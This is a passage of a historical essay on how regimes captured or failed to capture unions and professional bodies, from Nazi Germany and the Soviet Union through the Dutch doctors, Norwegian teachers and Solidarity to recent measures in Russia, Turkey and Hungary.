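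The union leader Leipart and Stauder, who led the doctors' associations, both offered Hitler their cooperation in March. Hitler received Stauder on 5 April, but Ley's men arrested Leipart on 2 May. The regime may have turned on the unions because it feared them. The Bundestag briefing calls them the only remaining force able to mobilize mass resistance. Or the Nazis may have hated them as part of the socialist movement, regardless of how much power they still had. The evidence does not fully show which explanation is right, because the unions most able to strike were also mostly socialist.

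Political hostility seems to explain which unions the Nazis attacked first and most violently, but they were not willing to leave even a friendly union independent. On 3 May a newspaper close to industry, quoted in *Die nationalsozialistische "Gleichschaltung" des Gewerkschaftsbundes der Angestellten (GDA) im Jahr 1933* (Watermann 2016), wrote that the old unions had been beyond saving since January. It contrasted them with more flexible and less politically burdened groups, such as a nationalist union of shop and office workers. Ley's circular was directed mainly at the socialist federations. The Christian unions escaped the worst of the May raids and submitted to him, but they too had ceased to exist by July.

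## What Soviet trade unions did after capture

Soviet trade unions worked under Communist Party control for about seventy years, compared with twelve for the German Labour Front, so they better show what a captured institution does over the long term. They insured workers, ran rest homes and handled complaints about unfair dismissal. They also enforced labor discipline, and by the 1930s they no longer bargained over wages or called strikes.

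### A minority that voted together

The tsars banned trade unions until the early twentieth century, so the most politically minded Russian workers joined secret parties instead. In *Soviet Trade Unions* (1950), which draws mainly on published party and union records, the Marxist historian Isaac Deutscher argues that the parties therefore overshadowed the unions as the unions developed. He notes that in 1902 the head of Moscow's political police sponsored unions to compete with the revolutionaries, who soon infiltrated them. In 1908 the Social Democratic Party, which then included both Lenin's Bolsheviks and the more moderate Mensheviks, decided to form party cells inside unions, starting in the factories.

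Several parties competed for control of the unions in 1917. The Mensheviks led at first, but the Bolsheviks had overtaken them by the end of the year. The Bolsheviks seized power that October, but capturing the unions took longer. Deutscher mentions that Mensheviks still led the Moscow printers' union in 1923.

In December 1919 the Bolsheviks, by then called the Communist Party, set detailed rules for voting as a bloc. Wherever a union had at least three party members, they had to form a cell, called a fraction, which took orders from a party committee outside the union. The fraction discussed each question before the union did. Its members could disagree in private but had to vote the same way. The committee could also order any Communist to give up an elected union post.

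Under this discipline, a candidate could win a union election even if most delegates preferred someone else. Suppose a union congress has 100 delegates, 40 of them Communists. If 21 of the 40 prefer a candidate for chairman, all 40 must vote for her, and she needs only 11 of the other 60 votes to win. If the party committee prefers someone else, all 40 must vote for that person instead.

The American sociologist Philip Selznick described the general method in *The Organizational Weapon* (1952), a study of Communist strategy. As Blumer explains in *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, Selznick thought that a disciplined party had to do four things to take over a body from within:

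1. Gain access, for example by placing a small, concealed group of members in a union.
2. Neutralize competing leaders, often by discrediting them.
3. Make its new position legitimate, so that ordinary members accept its authority.
4. Mobilize the body for the party's own purposes.

Infiltrators often win support by working hard for the organization's existing goals. In a union, they might be the most energetic organizers of a strike. The Nazis who joined clubs in Marburg had begun the first two steps before 1933.

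Blumer admired the book but thought Selznick should have paid more attention to failed takeovers, since those would show what makes an organization hard to capture. Russia is also an imperfect example of the method Selznick described, because from October 1917 the party had a government and a police force as well as its cells.

### Three plans for the unions

During the civil war after the revolution, the unions recruited soldiers, organized supplies and helped run industry. By 1920, Communists filled the governing bodies of most unions. As the war ended, the Communist Party, which claimed to govern as the workers' own party, had to decide what unions were for.

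With the railways close to a standstill, Trotsky had already dismissed the leaders of the railway workers' union, imposed military discipline and got the trains moving. When he suggested a similar "shake-up" in other unions, Mikhail Tomsky, the leading Communist trade unionist, attacked him openly. The dispute lasted all winter and ended at the party's Tenth Congress in March 1921, where delegates chose among three motions, which Deutscher sets out in detail.

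Trotsky and his ally Nikolai Bukharin wanted the state to absorb the unions gradually. In their view, the state already belonged to the workers, so unions should help it raise output rather than make demands of it. They proposed that the unions' top body and the council that ran the economy share between a third and half of their members.

The Workers' Opposition, led by the former labor commissar Alexander Shlyapnikov, wanted the unions to run the economy. It proposed that a national congress of producers elect economic managers and that the unions approve every appointment to an economic post. Grigory Zinoviev, speaking for Lenin's side, objected that most delegates to such a congress would not be party members and that many would support rival parties.

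Lenin took a position between them. In a December 1920 speech, published as *The Trade Unions, The Present Situation And Trotsky's Mistakes* (1921), he said that Russia was not quite a workers' state, because it was also a peasants' state and had become bureaucratic. He therefore wanted unions both "to protect the workers from their state" and to help the party persuade workers to defend it. The party was too small to reach everyone directly, so it needed "transmission belts" to the mass of working people.

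Lenin's motion won 336 votes, against 50 for Trotsky's and 18 for the Workers' Opposition. The resolution, *The Role of the Trade Unions under the Proletarian Dictatorship* (Lenin, 1921), called the unions a "school of communism." It put their membership at 6,970,000, of whom about half a million belonged to the party. These Communists were supposed to win over the others by patient persuasion. The membership figure is poor evidence of enthusiasm, because during the civil war whole factories had joined unions as a group, and individual workers had no right to leave.

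The resolution contradicted itself on leadership, saying that the organized masses must choose union leaders but also that the party must supervise the choice. Under the 1919 rules, the party would prevail if the two disagreed. Deutscher concludes that Lenin and Trotsky differed in theory more than in practice. Lenin's view remained official doctrine, but the unions of the 1930s looked much more like the ones Trotsky had proposed.

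### How the party removed Tomsky

Soon after the congress, the party's Central Committee demoted Tomsky. It sent its decision to the Communists on the unions' central council, who had to propose his removal to the full council as if it were their own idea. Tomsky was one of these Communists, so he had to vote for his own removal. He later returned to the leadership.

In 1922 the party required the chairman and secretary of every national union to have joined the party before the revolution. It continued to call for normal union elections, but Deutscher writes that officials were already rigging them by then.

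The unions still had some independence in the 1920s, when the government allowed a limited return of private business. Between 20,000 and 34,000 workers in state industry went on strike each year from 1924 to 1927. According to the labor commissar, nearly 2.5 million workers a year took part in disputes that ended in arbitration. Mass unemployment made striking risky, and in 1925 the party gave managers the right to demand compulsory arbitration. At a union congress in 1926, some delegates said collective bargaining had become a sham.

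The final break came over Joseph Stalin's First Five-Year Plan, which put heavy industry ahead of consumer goods. Tomsky feared that such rapid industrialization would be ruthless, and it was bound to give managers more power over the unions. At the union congress of December 1928, he said that many unofficial strikes had broken out because union officials had lost touch with workers. He also said that members were afraid to speak their minds because critics were sure to be labeled counter-revolutionaries, and he called for real elections.

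The Politburo, the party's top committee, had instructed the Communist delegates not to re-elect Tomsky as chairman, and they obeyed in a closed meeting. In April 1929 a party conference condemned him and his allies. The same party discipline had helped Tomsky defeat Trotsky's supporters at earlier union congresses. When the party turned against him, it had already left union members no independent way to defend him.

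His complaint about fear suggests that capture also harmed the party. To work as a transmission belt, unions had to report workers' problems to the party as well as pass down its orders. Because workers were afraid to tell union officials what was wrong, the first sign of trouble could be an unofficial strike.

### From bargaining to benefits

The Five-Year Plan fixed the country's total wage bill in advance, which left unions almost nothing to bargain over. Deutscher says their leaders may have argued privately for higher wages before the government adopted a plan, but he found no way to tell whether they did. Once a plan was in force, no union official would risk trying to change it.

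The government gave the unions other work instead. In 1933 it abolished its labor ministry, the Commissariat of Labor, and transferred the ministry's functions and funds to the unions. They administered sick pay and disability pensions, inspected factories for safety and ran rest homes. Before the Second World War they owned 853 sanatoria and rest homes, with room for 161,000 people. By 1948 about a million union members were helping to run the insurance system in their workplaces, mostly without pay.

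Union membership was voluntary in theory, but a worker who stayed out lost half of any sick pay. Under a decree of December 1938, the amount also depended on how long the worker had stayed in the same job:

| Time in the job | Sick pay for members, as a share of wages | Sick pay for non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 50% | 25% |
| 2 to 3 years | 60% | 30% |
| 3 to 6 years | 80% | 40% |
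| Over 6 years | 100% | 50% |

Dues were about 1 percent of wages by then, so membership paid for itself after roughly a week of illness a year for someone with more than six years in a job, and after about two weeks for a new worker. Membership also had other benefits, such as rest homes, so it made sense to join even for people who expected the union to do nothing about their wages.

The unions had 66 million members by the mid-1960s, according to Pestoff's *Soviet Non-Governmental Organizations*. *How to Keep Society under Control and Put People to Work* (2019), an article in the Estonian history journal *Tuna*, reports that even people openly opposed to the Soviet regime took membership for granted. Near-universal membership therefore revealed very little about what workers thought of the unions or the government.

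Benefits also gave the state a way to discipline workers. The 1938 decree raised the wait for a first paid holiday from five and a half months to eleven. People who quit without permission could lose their homes within ten days. Nikolai Shvernik, Tomsky's successor, signed the decree for the unions alongside Stalin and the head of the government, Vyacheslav Molotov. A free union would probably have fought such a measure.

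The decree was meant to stop workers from changing jobs so often. Because they could not strike, many left for another factory or mine in search of better food and housing. In the coal mines of the Donets Basin, 423,000 people left during 1932 and 458,000 arrived. Deutscher calls this turnover the substitute for strikes. The government responded by offering longer holidays to people who stayed, and Stalin gave turnover as a reason to raise the pay of skilled workers. But the miners who left had nobody to bargain for them, so they could not offer to stay in return for better housing.

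The unions' practical work helps explain why the party kept them. They recruited peasants for industry, trained them, and supplied the volunteers who handled insurance claims. AI could make unions less useful to the party by doing much of the paperwork and detecting discontent without relying on frightened members to report it. It would be harder for AI to replace the influence of a delegate who had worked beside the same people for years.

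### A union founded by order

The party founded the writers' union itself, so it did not have to win over an existing one from within. In April 1932 its Central Committee dissolved the competing literary associations and ordered the creation of a single Union of Soviet Writers, which held its first congress in 1934.

The Writers' Union also offered benefits, including apartments and country houses, but its main hold over members was that writers outside it had great difficulty making a living from literature. This made it more like Joseph Goebbels's Reich Culture Chamber than the unions Tomsky had led. The union expelled Boris Pasternak in 1958, after he had published *Doctor Zhivago* abroad and won the Nobel Prize.

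### What workers could still get

Pestoff, writing in the late 1970s, objected that Western scholars had assumed Soviet associations were mere transmission belts and so had hardly studied them. He drew on Emily Clark Brown's 1966 book, which described how unions handled individual complaints. From 1922 on, a worker could take a grievance first to a joint commission of workers and managers, then to a factory committee, and finally to a local court.

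A bus driver could use this system to challenge an illegal dismissal or a mistake in her pay, but not to dispute the wage rate itself or the terms of a new collective agreement. Strikes were not formally illegal, but officials strongly disapproved of them. If workers walked out, the authorities blamed both the managers and the union officers, and usually settled the complaint quickly. Local union officers therefore had their own reason to deal with problems before anyone stopped work.

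In the 1930s some local union officials went further and sided with workers against the party. From 1935 the government promoted Stakhanovism, a campaign named after a miner who had reportedly cut fourteen times his quota of coal in one shift. Managers used these records to raise everyone's quotas. Workers sometimes hid or damaged the record-breakers' tools, and Deutscher found press reports that implicated junior union officials. In April 1937 Stalin and Molotov complained that unions were refusing to expose "wreckers."

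The unions were among the main victims of the purges that followed. In March 1939 Shvernik reported that 70 to 80 percent of the members of factory union committees had been replaced, along with 96 percent of the members of the unions' central committees. This turnover did not make every factory committee follow the rules. A month later the central council was still complaining that factory committees paid sick benefits without checking how long people had been in their jobs.

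The historian Yannis Kokosalakis found similar friction in the archives of a Leningrad engineering works, though his evidence concerns party cells rather than unions. In *Soviet Communists on the Factory Floor*, he describes an April 1926 meeting where Sergei Kirov, the regional party leader, asked roughly 1,000 party members and sympathizers to help save money. Speaker after speaker blamed the office staff for waste, and only the factory's director defended them. In February 1940, when labor discipline was becoming much harsher and the country was at war with Finland, the factory's party members declined to elect a later director to their committee.

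Kokosalakis argues that the leadership put up with such trouble because it needed ordinary members to keep watch on managers and officials. That gave the members some influence, but they were usually criticizing people whom the leadership also wanted to control. Criticism could also be dangerous. Ter-Asaturov, a draftsman who had attacked the factory's bureaucracy in 1927, became the factory's director in 1936 and was arrested and executed the next year, during a wave of repression that workers' denunciations had helped to drive.

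The revisionist evidence shows that these bodies did more than pass on orders. They could correct a manager's mistake, and local officials sometimes bent the rules in workers' favor. But no union in these examples changed a national policy that the party leadership wanted to keep. Our bus driver might get her job back, but she and her colleagues could not use the union to win a raise the plan did not allow.

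### Telling a captured union from a free one

Free unions also provide insurance, run holiday homes and get dismissed members their jobs back. Someone who judged unions only by their services might have preferred a Soviet union to a poor but independent one. Three other questions are more useful for telling whether a union has been captured.

**Who picks the leaders?** The test is whether a candidate whom the outside power opposes can win and stay in office. Elections alone are not enough, since Soviet unions held them too, and Tomsky could not stay in office once the party opposed him. A free union may have dull elections and the same chairman for twenty years, as long as its members can replace him.

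If members can leave and start another union, the leaders have a reason to listen to them. Soviet workers lost this option early. In late 1917, factory committees tried to form their own national organization, but the unions, with Bolshevik encouragement, stopped them and absorbed the committees. A free union may have no rival because its members are satisfied, so the test is whether they would be allowed to form one. China's official unions fail this test today, and Polish workers challenged a similar monopoly when they founded Solidarity in 1980.

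One test of whether a union has been captured is whether it can strike. For a medical association or a choir, the equivalent is whether it can refuse to take part in something. Free unions often promise not to strike while a contract lasts, and many countries forbid police strikes, so a limit on striking does not prove capture. A union's never supporting a strike against the ruling party, whatever its members want, is much stronger evidence. The walkouts Brown described do not show that the union could strike, because workers organized them without it.

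In the Soviet case, asking about rivals would have given the earliest warning, in late 1917. By 1922 the party also controlled who could lead a national union, but tens of thousands of workers still went on strike each year in the mid-1920s, and the unions' benefits kept growing long after that.

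## Why some takeovers failed in the Netherlands, Norway and Poland

Blumer wanted Selznick to say more about failed takeovers. Three of the best known are the Nazi attempts to enroll Dutch doctors and Norwegian teachers in compulsory organizations during the Second World War, and the Polish government's attempt to crush the trade union Solidarity in the 1980s. The doctors and the Polish workers lost their legal organizations, and the Norwegian teachers walked out of theirs, but all three groups continued to act together.

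### Dutch doctors and the Chamber of Physicians

When Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, Dutch doctors had a national medical society, founded in 1849, and some experience of refusing work as a group. In 1912 the society, which then included nearly all the country's doctors, had bound its members not to work for any new health insurance fund that failed to meet four conditions, according to Onze Eeuw's *Uit den strijd tusschen geneesheeren en verzekerden in Duitschland* (1913).

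The occupiers first demanded a seat on the society's main board for a doctor from the Dutch Nazi party, the NSB. Unlike the leaders of the German medical associations in 1933, many Dutch doctors were appalled. *'De zoon, op wie zij trots was'* (Schoolmann and Flipse, 2019), a history of the society and its journal, describes how members sent one another anonymous circulars urging everyone to resign. Mass resignations would leave the Nazis with the society's name and board but few of its doctors. An underground network called Medisch Contact ("Medical Contact") grew out of the members' personal ties.

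In December 1941 thousands of Dutch doctors signed a letter of protest, according to the Center for Holocaust and Genocide Education's *Julius de Clercq Zubli*. That month the Germans dissolved the Dutch medical society and gave its work to a new Chamber of Physicians. Bervoets (1982), in *Inventaris van het archief van de Nederlandse Maatschappij tot Bevordering der Geneeskunst*, dates the dissolution and transfer to 1942 and adds that the society's board resigned and organized the resistance.

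All this came too late for Jewish doctors. From May 1941 the Nazis barred them from treating non-Jewish patients (Tammes, 2019, *Medical sabotage by Jewish doctors in Nazi-occupied Netherlands and Holocaust survival*). Joods Monument's *Jewish physicians* dates the ban to March and reports that some doctors lost all their patients overnight. Tammes cites a count of 534 doctors whom the Nazis classified as Jewish, 211 of whom did not survive the occupation.

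Parts of the profession also adapted before the occupiers required it, as German associations had done before. The leading medical journal soon excluded its Jewish contributors on its lawyer's advice. It also dismissed the Jewish agent who had handled its advertising for decades, because the editor wanted to avoid the occupiers' attention. After the war, Medisch Contact refused to publish its notices in the journal.

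### Was it a strike?

Loe de Jong, who wrote the official Dutch history of the war, describes the doctors' main protest in a text translated online as *Prof. Dr. Loe de Jong*. The decree that set up the Chamber made every doctor a member. In 1942 each doctor received a registration form, and almost all refused to fill it in or pay the fee. Early in 1943 the authorities fined a few of them 1,000 guilders each, a large sum at the time.

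A lawyer then found that the decree let doctors leave the Chamber by declaring that they were giving up the practice of medicine. Almost all the doctors sent such a letter to the Chamber's president. One Thursday morning in late March 1943, they covered up the word for "physician" on their nameplates, but they went on treating patients.

A more dramatic version is better known in English. Time's wartime news item *Dutch Doctor Strike* reported that 6,200 doctors had shut their offices and that the Nazis had jailed hundreds of them. It said the country had almost no medical service for weeks, until fear of epidemics made the Nazis give in. Bush (2012) repeats most of this in *Doctors Strike Against Nazism* and says that 97 percent of the profession went on strike.

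De Jong's version is more credible because he had access to Dutch records that were unavailable to a magazine abroad in wartime. De Jong (1975) calls the event a "demonstration" in *Het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden in de Tweede Wereldoorlog*. Surviving records also support him. EHRI's catalog entry *Stukken betreffende het conform artikel 5 lid 2 van de Artsenverordening afleggen* lists papers from 2 to 6 April 1943 about doctors' declarations of renunciation under Article 5 of the decree. The doctors therefore gave up their profession on paper but kept practicing it, so the protest was neither a strike nor a real surrender of licenses. The figure of 6,200 comes from the strike accounts, but it is compatible with De Jong's "almost all."

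De Jong writes that the doctors were still entitled to practice, but they were taking a risk. The matching decree for dentists suspended the right to practice while a renunciation was in force, and a dentist could withdraw a renunciation only with the consent of the dental chamber's president. If the doctors' decree had the same terms, their letters gave the Nazis a legal reason to close nearly every practice in the country. The Nazis could hardly use it, because the Netherlands would have had almost no doctors left.

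The public backed the protest, and patients and neighbors urged the few doctors who had not joined to do so. Within about a week the two sides compromised. The doctors uncovered their nameplates, and the authorities stopped pressing them to act as members of the Chamber. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the Netherlands for Hitler, largely gave up on the Chamber.

The truce did not protect doctors for long. *Dutch Doctors' Warning to Nazis* (Manawatu Times, July 1943) reported reprisals after doctors sent Seyss-Inquart a manifesto about hunger and the deaths in concentration camps of young men who had refused to work in Germany. Many doctors had gone into hiding, and the authorities had sealed their surgeries. The story of a strike in March may include later events like these.

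### What happened to an open strike

Five weeks after the doctors covered their nameplates, the occupiers faced a real strike. On 29 April 1943 the German commander announced that about 300,000 former Dutch soldiers had to return to captivity. Workers at the Stork machine factory in Hengelo walked out that afternoon. The news spread by telephone, and by the next day most of the country was on strike. Miners, dairy workers, bus drivers and staff of the Philips electronics company took part.

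The Germans set up summary courts and told their police to fire on gatherings without warning. They executed 80 strikers, and police and SS troops shot dead nearly 100 other people in the streets. Most people went back to work within days, but the strike led businesses and employment offices to become so obstructive that the Germans managed to deport only 11,000 of the 300,000 men.

The doctors' protest was much safer, partly because it did not interrupt anything the Germans needed immediately. The Germans could back down over membership of a chamber without losing any coal production. A general strike threatened the war effort and could have spread to Belgium and France, so they had a much stronger reason to crush it.

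### Norwegian teachers and identical letters

Germany occupied Norway in 1940. The following year Josef Terboven, Hitler's commissioner there, tried to make teachers sign a declaration of loyalty. Einar Høigård, a teacher at Oslo's Cathedral School, drafted a refusal that others copied. Teachers then left their unions and set up illegal organizations, according to *Lararprotester 1942* (2026).

In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, the Norwegian Nazi who nominally headed the government, ordered all teachers to join a new union that would require them to teach Nazi doctrine, according to the Norwegian university NTNU. The Nazi party completely controlled the union, and teachers who did not join faced penalties, according to *Articles about Sami school history*. Quisling also founded a compulsory youth movement for children from the age of ten.

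On 20 February, about 12,000 of the country's 14,000 teachers mailed the education department identically worded letters refusing to join, as AwesomeStories describes. The shared text made it easy for nervous teachers to take part and harder for the police to identify leaders from their letters. Within two days, clergy across Norway had read out a manifesto in church against Nazi control of education. The government did not control what clergy said in church, so people who had never seen a teacher's letter could hear about the dispute on Sunday.

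Estimates of how many teachers refused vary. *«Propaganda is rejected at school»* (Odini, 2021) gives 8,000, while a Time report gives about 98 percent. The most common figure, 12,000, would be about 86 percent.

Quisling closed the schools for a month. When that failed, police arrested about 1,100 male teachers on 20 March, roughly 8 percent of the profession. The Zinn Education Project's *Norwegian Teachers Resist Nazi Curriculum* puts the total at more than 1,300. At one camp, the authorities marched the prisoners through a room and asked each whether he would withdraw his protest. Only 32 agreed, according to the Future of Freedom Foundation, an American libertarian group that presents the story as an example of resistance.

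On 31 March the authorities put 499 of the prisoners into cattle cars and then onto a steamer built for 100 passengers. After 13 days they reached Kirkenes, in the Arctic, where the Germans made them build roads, as Barents Observer's *70 years anniversary for teachers' resistance* describes. One teacher died there, and several others were injured by the work.

By mid-May the education department had abandoned its plan for a Nazi teachers' organization, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. The imprisoned teachers offered to go back to their schools but at first got no reply. In August, the Gisborne Herald's *Release in Norway* (1942) reported that most of 700 arrested teachers were free and back at work without declaring loyalty to Quisling. All the prisoners had returned from the camp by 4 November.

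The database suggests that Quisling feared losing whatever legitimacy he still had. The newspaper report credited the German army, which did not want unrest in Norway when the Allies might invade. Both explanations are plausible, and both factors may have contributed. If the second is right, the teachers succeeded partly because of a possible Allied invasion, and few unions can count on a military threat like that.

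Quisling had shown that he could do without lessons for a month, but he needed willing adults to teach Nazi doctrine in thousands of classrooms. Arresting more teachers would not have achieved this, because force could not easily make them convincing.

### Solidarity and the underground union

Poland's Communist government already controlled the official unions, so workers who wanted an independent one had to start it themselves. In July 1980 employees at a factory in Świdnik stopped work but stayed off the streets, where the police could have attacked them. They won a written agreement from the local authorities. Strikes spread to the Baltic coast in August. Committees there linked many workplaces, so the government could not settle with one factory and isolate the rest. It agreed to let workers form their own union, and Solidarity became the first independent union recognized by a Soviet-bloc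 government.

By September 1981 Solidarity had about 10 million members, a third of Poland's working-age population. It was organized by region, so a bus driver and a shipyard worker in Gdańsk belonged to the same regional body. Soviet unions grouped workers by industry, and each union was run from Moscow. Each Solidarity region had its own leaders and could carry on if it lost contact with the national leadership.

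The government tested this structure on the night of 12 December 1981, just before it declared martial law. Police in Gdańsk detained about 30 members of Solidarity's National Commission, who had met there that day. Nationwide, the authorities interned about 5,000 people within days and 10,000 in all, according to Kuryer Polski's *Martial Law 1981*. The total was about one person for every thousand Solidarity members. Like Robert Ley in 1933, the government mainly targeted the leaders.

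Some Solidarity leaders escaped and formed an underground coordinating committee. Workers held short protest strikes in the spring of 1982, one lasting just 15 minutes, and larger strikes and street battles with riot police followed in June. According to *Solidarity part three*, an account on the socialist site Counterfire, the committee then called on workers to stop striking and to lay flowers and light candles instead. This put less pressure on the government, but it was also much less risky for people who could lose their jobs or freedom.

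Underground activists risked arrest and detention. One of them, Maciej Lopinski, lost the right to work as a journalist under martial law and began writing for the illegal press. In December 1982 the police arrested him and a colleague, Mariusz Wilk, on suspicion of belonging to a secret Solidarity structure. Lopinski spent several months in detention before his release on health grounds. He and Wilk later published *Konspira* (1990), a book about the underground, with a third author, Moskit.

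Illegal printing kept Solidarity's members in touch. *Opposition and Church in Poland* describes weekly or monthly regional newspapers, and secret classes of 15 to 20 students that moved between private homes. In a 1985 poll, 26 percent of respondents said they received underground publications regularly and another 47 percent irregularly. The union's own research office ran the poll, and hardly anyone refused to answer, which suggests that the respondents were mainly people who trusted the union. Even so, underground papers clearly reached well beyond a small group of activists.

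Churches gave activists places to meet that the party did not run. Pope John Paul II, who was Polish, and the United States may also have given the union as much as $50 million during its underground years, according to *Solidarity (Polish trade union)* (2018). *The Committee in Support of Solidarity*, from the Institute for Democracy in Eastern Europe, describes a committee that supporters in the United States formed on the day martial law began. A government that can cut off a union's dues and seize its presses has less control over donors in another country.

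In 1989 the government negotiated with Solidarity in the round table talks. The union regained its legal status in April, semi-free elections followed, and by the end of August Solidarity led a coalition government. Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, won the presidency in December 1990.

Solidarity was only part of the reason the takeover failed. The Polish economy was in serious trouble, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was no longer willing to keep Communist governments in power by force. But the government still needed someone to negotiate with, and seven years after martial law was imposed, Solidarity had leaders whom many workers recognized.

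### Work the regime needed and news it could not stop

All three groups did work that the regime could not easily get from anyone else, and they could coordinate without channels it controlled.

The Dutch doctors and Norwegian teachers mostly refused to join or obey an organization, rather than refusing to work. This protected them because the regime could not punish them all without losing their work. Solidarity went further by using strikes to win recognition. Once striking became too dangerous, Solidarity also relied more on keeping people organized than on stopping production.

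Refusal was much less effective when the Nazis needed only a few willing people, which fits the earlier calculation about doctors. Early in 1942 they wanted Jewish doctors to examine unemployed Jewish men for labor camps. Tammes writes that most Jewish doctors favored refusing, even though Nazi-minded doctors would then do the job. Some agreed to examine the men and declared more than half of them unfit, but Nazi-minded doctors soon replaced these doctors.

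People whose work the Nazis did not want to keep had even less protection. In July 1942 the Germans sent Jews in Amsterdam summonses to report for deportation. Many ignored them, according to De Jong's official history. On 14 July German police rounded up Jews in the streets and threatened to send them to the Mauthausen concentration camp unless those who had been summoned reported. Refusing in large numbers did not help, because the regime lost nothing it valued by using force.

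The doctors communicated through anonymous circulars and personal contacts, the teachers through the post and pulpits, and Solidarity through illegal newspapers. None of these channels was completely safe from the police, but they worked because the regime could not edit the messages or quietly stop them from reaching most members. The official Dutch medical journal would have been no use for organizing resistance, because its editor was trying to stay on polite terms with the Chamber.

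A separate organization also let members leave a captured one and stay in contact with each other. Dutch doctors could leave their society because Medisch Contact connected them outside it. A German doctor who left the medical associations in 1933 would have had fewer colleagues to act with, unless they had already set up a similar organization.

### Patriotism and the problem of selected cases

The strongest reason not to apply these lessons elsewhere is that the Dutch and Norwegian regimes were foreign occupations. A teacher who refused to join Quisling's union was defending Norway as well as her profession, and her neighbors were likely to admire her for it. German doctors in 1933, by contrast, faced a German government that many of them supported. Poland is not a clear exception, because many Poles regarded their own government as imposed by Moscow.

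Patriotism alone was not enough to stop a takeover. The occupiers also created a Chamber of Culture in the Netherlands, modeled on Goebbels's, and required everyone in the arts to register. By August 1944 it had 42,000 members, from prominent artists to organ grinders. They lived under the same occupation as the doctors, but the regime could do without a musician more easily than a doctor. Resistance could also succeed without a foreign enemy, as in 1934, when German churchgoers helped get the Protestant bishops of Bavaria and Württemberg reinstated.

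Another difficulty is that people remember successful resistance better than failed resistance. Belgium, also under German occupation, had an Order of Physicians from November 1941 until September 1944. *Un "Ordre des Médecins" de guerre* (Noterman, 2010) calls it a perverted outcome of a 1938 Belgian law. A comparison of every profession in occupied Europe might find many more cases like Belgium's, including some where members had both essential work and a safe way to communicate. Those two features may therefore help an institution resist but not be enough to save it.

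Some of the accounts were also written to promote a cause. The Norwegian government in exile published a booklet about the teachers in 1942, when it wanted the Allies to see Norwegians resisting. In 1958 Gene Sharp, who later became a leading theorist of nonviolent action, wrote another to show how the teachers' tactics could help other groups. Norwegian SciTech News' *When 1100 teachers defied Hitler and won* (2023) lists both as further reading. The main events are not in doubt, but writers with these aims had little reason to look for a group of teachers who tried the same tactics and failed.

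Whether a takeover counts as a failure also depends on when it is judged. In 1985 Solidarity was illegal, its membership was a fraction of what it had been, and the government that had banned it was still in power. Anyone comparing takeovers that year would probably have counted Poland as a success for the regime.

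## Capture by law, money and rival bodies since 1990

Poland's Communist government failed to get rid of Solidarity by force. Since 1990, governments have often tried slower methods, such as giving organisations damaging labels, putting them under new owners, placing party cells in their offices or setting up competing associations. Russia, Turkey and Hungary did this while their courts continued to operate and elections continued to be held, although Russian elections no longer offered voters much choice.

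### Russia's "foreign agent" label

A July 2012 law required Russian nongovernmental organizations to register as "foreign agents" if they took money from abroad and engaged in political activity, which could mean simply trying to influence public opinion about government policy. Many Russians associate the phrase "foreign agent" with spying. A registered group had to print the label on everything it published, report regularly to the Justice Ministry and pay for audits. Hardly any groups registered voluntarily, so in 2014 parliament let the ministry register them without their consent.

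The Russian government said the public deserved to know who was paying for political campaigns, and compared the law to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. Critics replied that the American law covers people who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, while the Russian law required only a foreign donation. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of 73 Russian organizations in June 2022. The Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, had already expelled Russia, and the Russian government ignored the ruling.

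Parliament kept widening the law:

| Year | Who could now receive the label |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Organizations with foreign money and political activity |
| 2017 | Foreign-funded media outlets |
| 2019–2020 | Individuals and unregistered groups |
| 2022 | Anyone the authorities consider "under foreign influence," even without foreign money |

The penalties also grew. Since 2024 people with the label have been unable to stand for election, and since 2025 some of their income, such as royalties and rent, has gone into an account they cannot use until the label is lifted. By 2025 the ministry had labeled about 1,000 people and organizations.

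In December 2021, Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, which documented Soviet repression, mainly for failing to print the "foreign agent" label on its material. The election monitoring group Golos shut itself down in July 2025, two months after a court sentenced its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, to five years in prison.

The law destroyed both groups without capturing them, since neither ever took orders from the government. It comes closer to capturing groups that drop their foreign donors to avoid the label. A presidential fund has offered grants to Russian organizations since 2017. A charity that runs a women's shelter on such a grant may do valuable work, but it has good reason not to criticize the police.

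### Turkey's second bar associations

Turkish lawyers in private practice must belong to a bar association, and until 2020 each province had only one. In April that year the Ankara bar criticized the head of the state's religious authority for a sermon that linked homosexuality to disease. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan soon called for changes to the bar associations, and parliament passed them in July.

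In any province with more than 5,000 lawyers, a group of at least 2,000 could now found another bar. Only Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir were large enough. The law also changed how many delegates each bar sends to choose the leaders of the national union. Each bar now sends its president and three others, plus one for every 5,000 members. A bar with 100 lawyers therefore gets four votes and a bar with 45,000 gets 13, so a lawyer in the small bar has nearly 140 times as much weight as one in the large bar. The largest bars, which were often the government's loudest critics, lost most of their delegates.

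The government argued that lawyers deserved a choice, that the big bar associations had become political, and that small provinces needed fairer representation. Most bar leaders opposed the law, and some marched to Ankara in protest. They warned that lawyers would join bars that shared their politics, so a judge could guess a lawyer's views from the name of her bar. The Constitutional Court refused to strike the law down.

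A second bar opened in Istanbul that autumn and later in Ankara, but the original Istanbul bar kept most of its members and had more than 60,000 by 2024. The new voting rules did not give the government control of the national union. In December 2021 the union's delegates replaced their president, whom many lawyers thought too close to the government, with Erinç Sağkan, a leading opponent of the law.

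The rival bars were weak because they had no monopoly. Istanbul lawyers could stay in the original bar and still practice, whereas German workers in 1933 had only the Labour Front to join. The authorities have since put more direct pressure on the Istanbul bar. In March 2025 a court ordered the removal of its president, İbrahim Kaboğlu, and his board over a statement about the killing of two journalists in Syria. They stayed in office while they appealed.

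### Hungary's university foundations

From 2019, and mostly in 2021, Viktor Orbán's government handed most of Hungary's state universities to foundations. Each foundation received its university's property and had a board of trustees with the final say over the university's budget and rules. Many board members had strong links to the government and held their seats for life, according to Science|Business' *Orbán election defeat brings hope Hungary’s Horizon Europe ban will be lifted*.

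The government said foundations would free universities from slow budget rules and bring them closer to employers. Critics saw them as a way for Orbán's allies to keep control of the universities even if he lost an election. At the University of Theatre and Film Arts in Budapest, students occupied the building for about ten weeks in 2020 to protest against their new board, but the board stayed in place.

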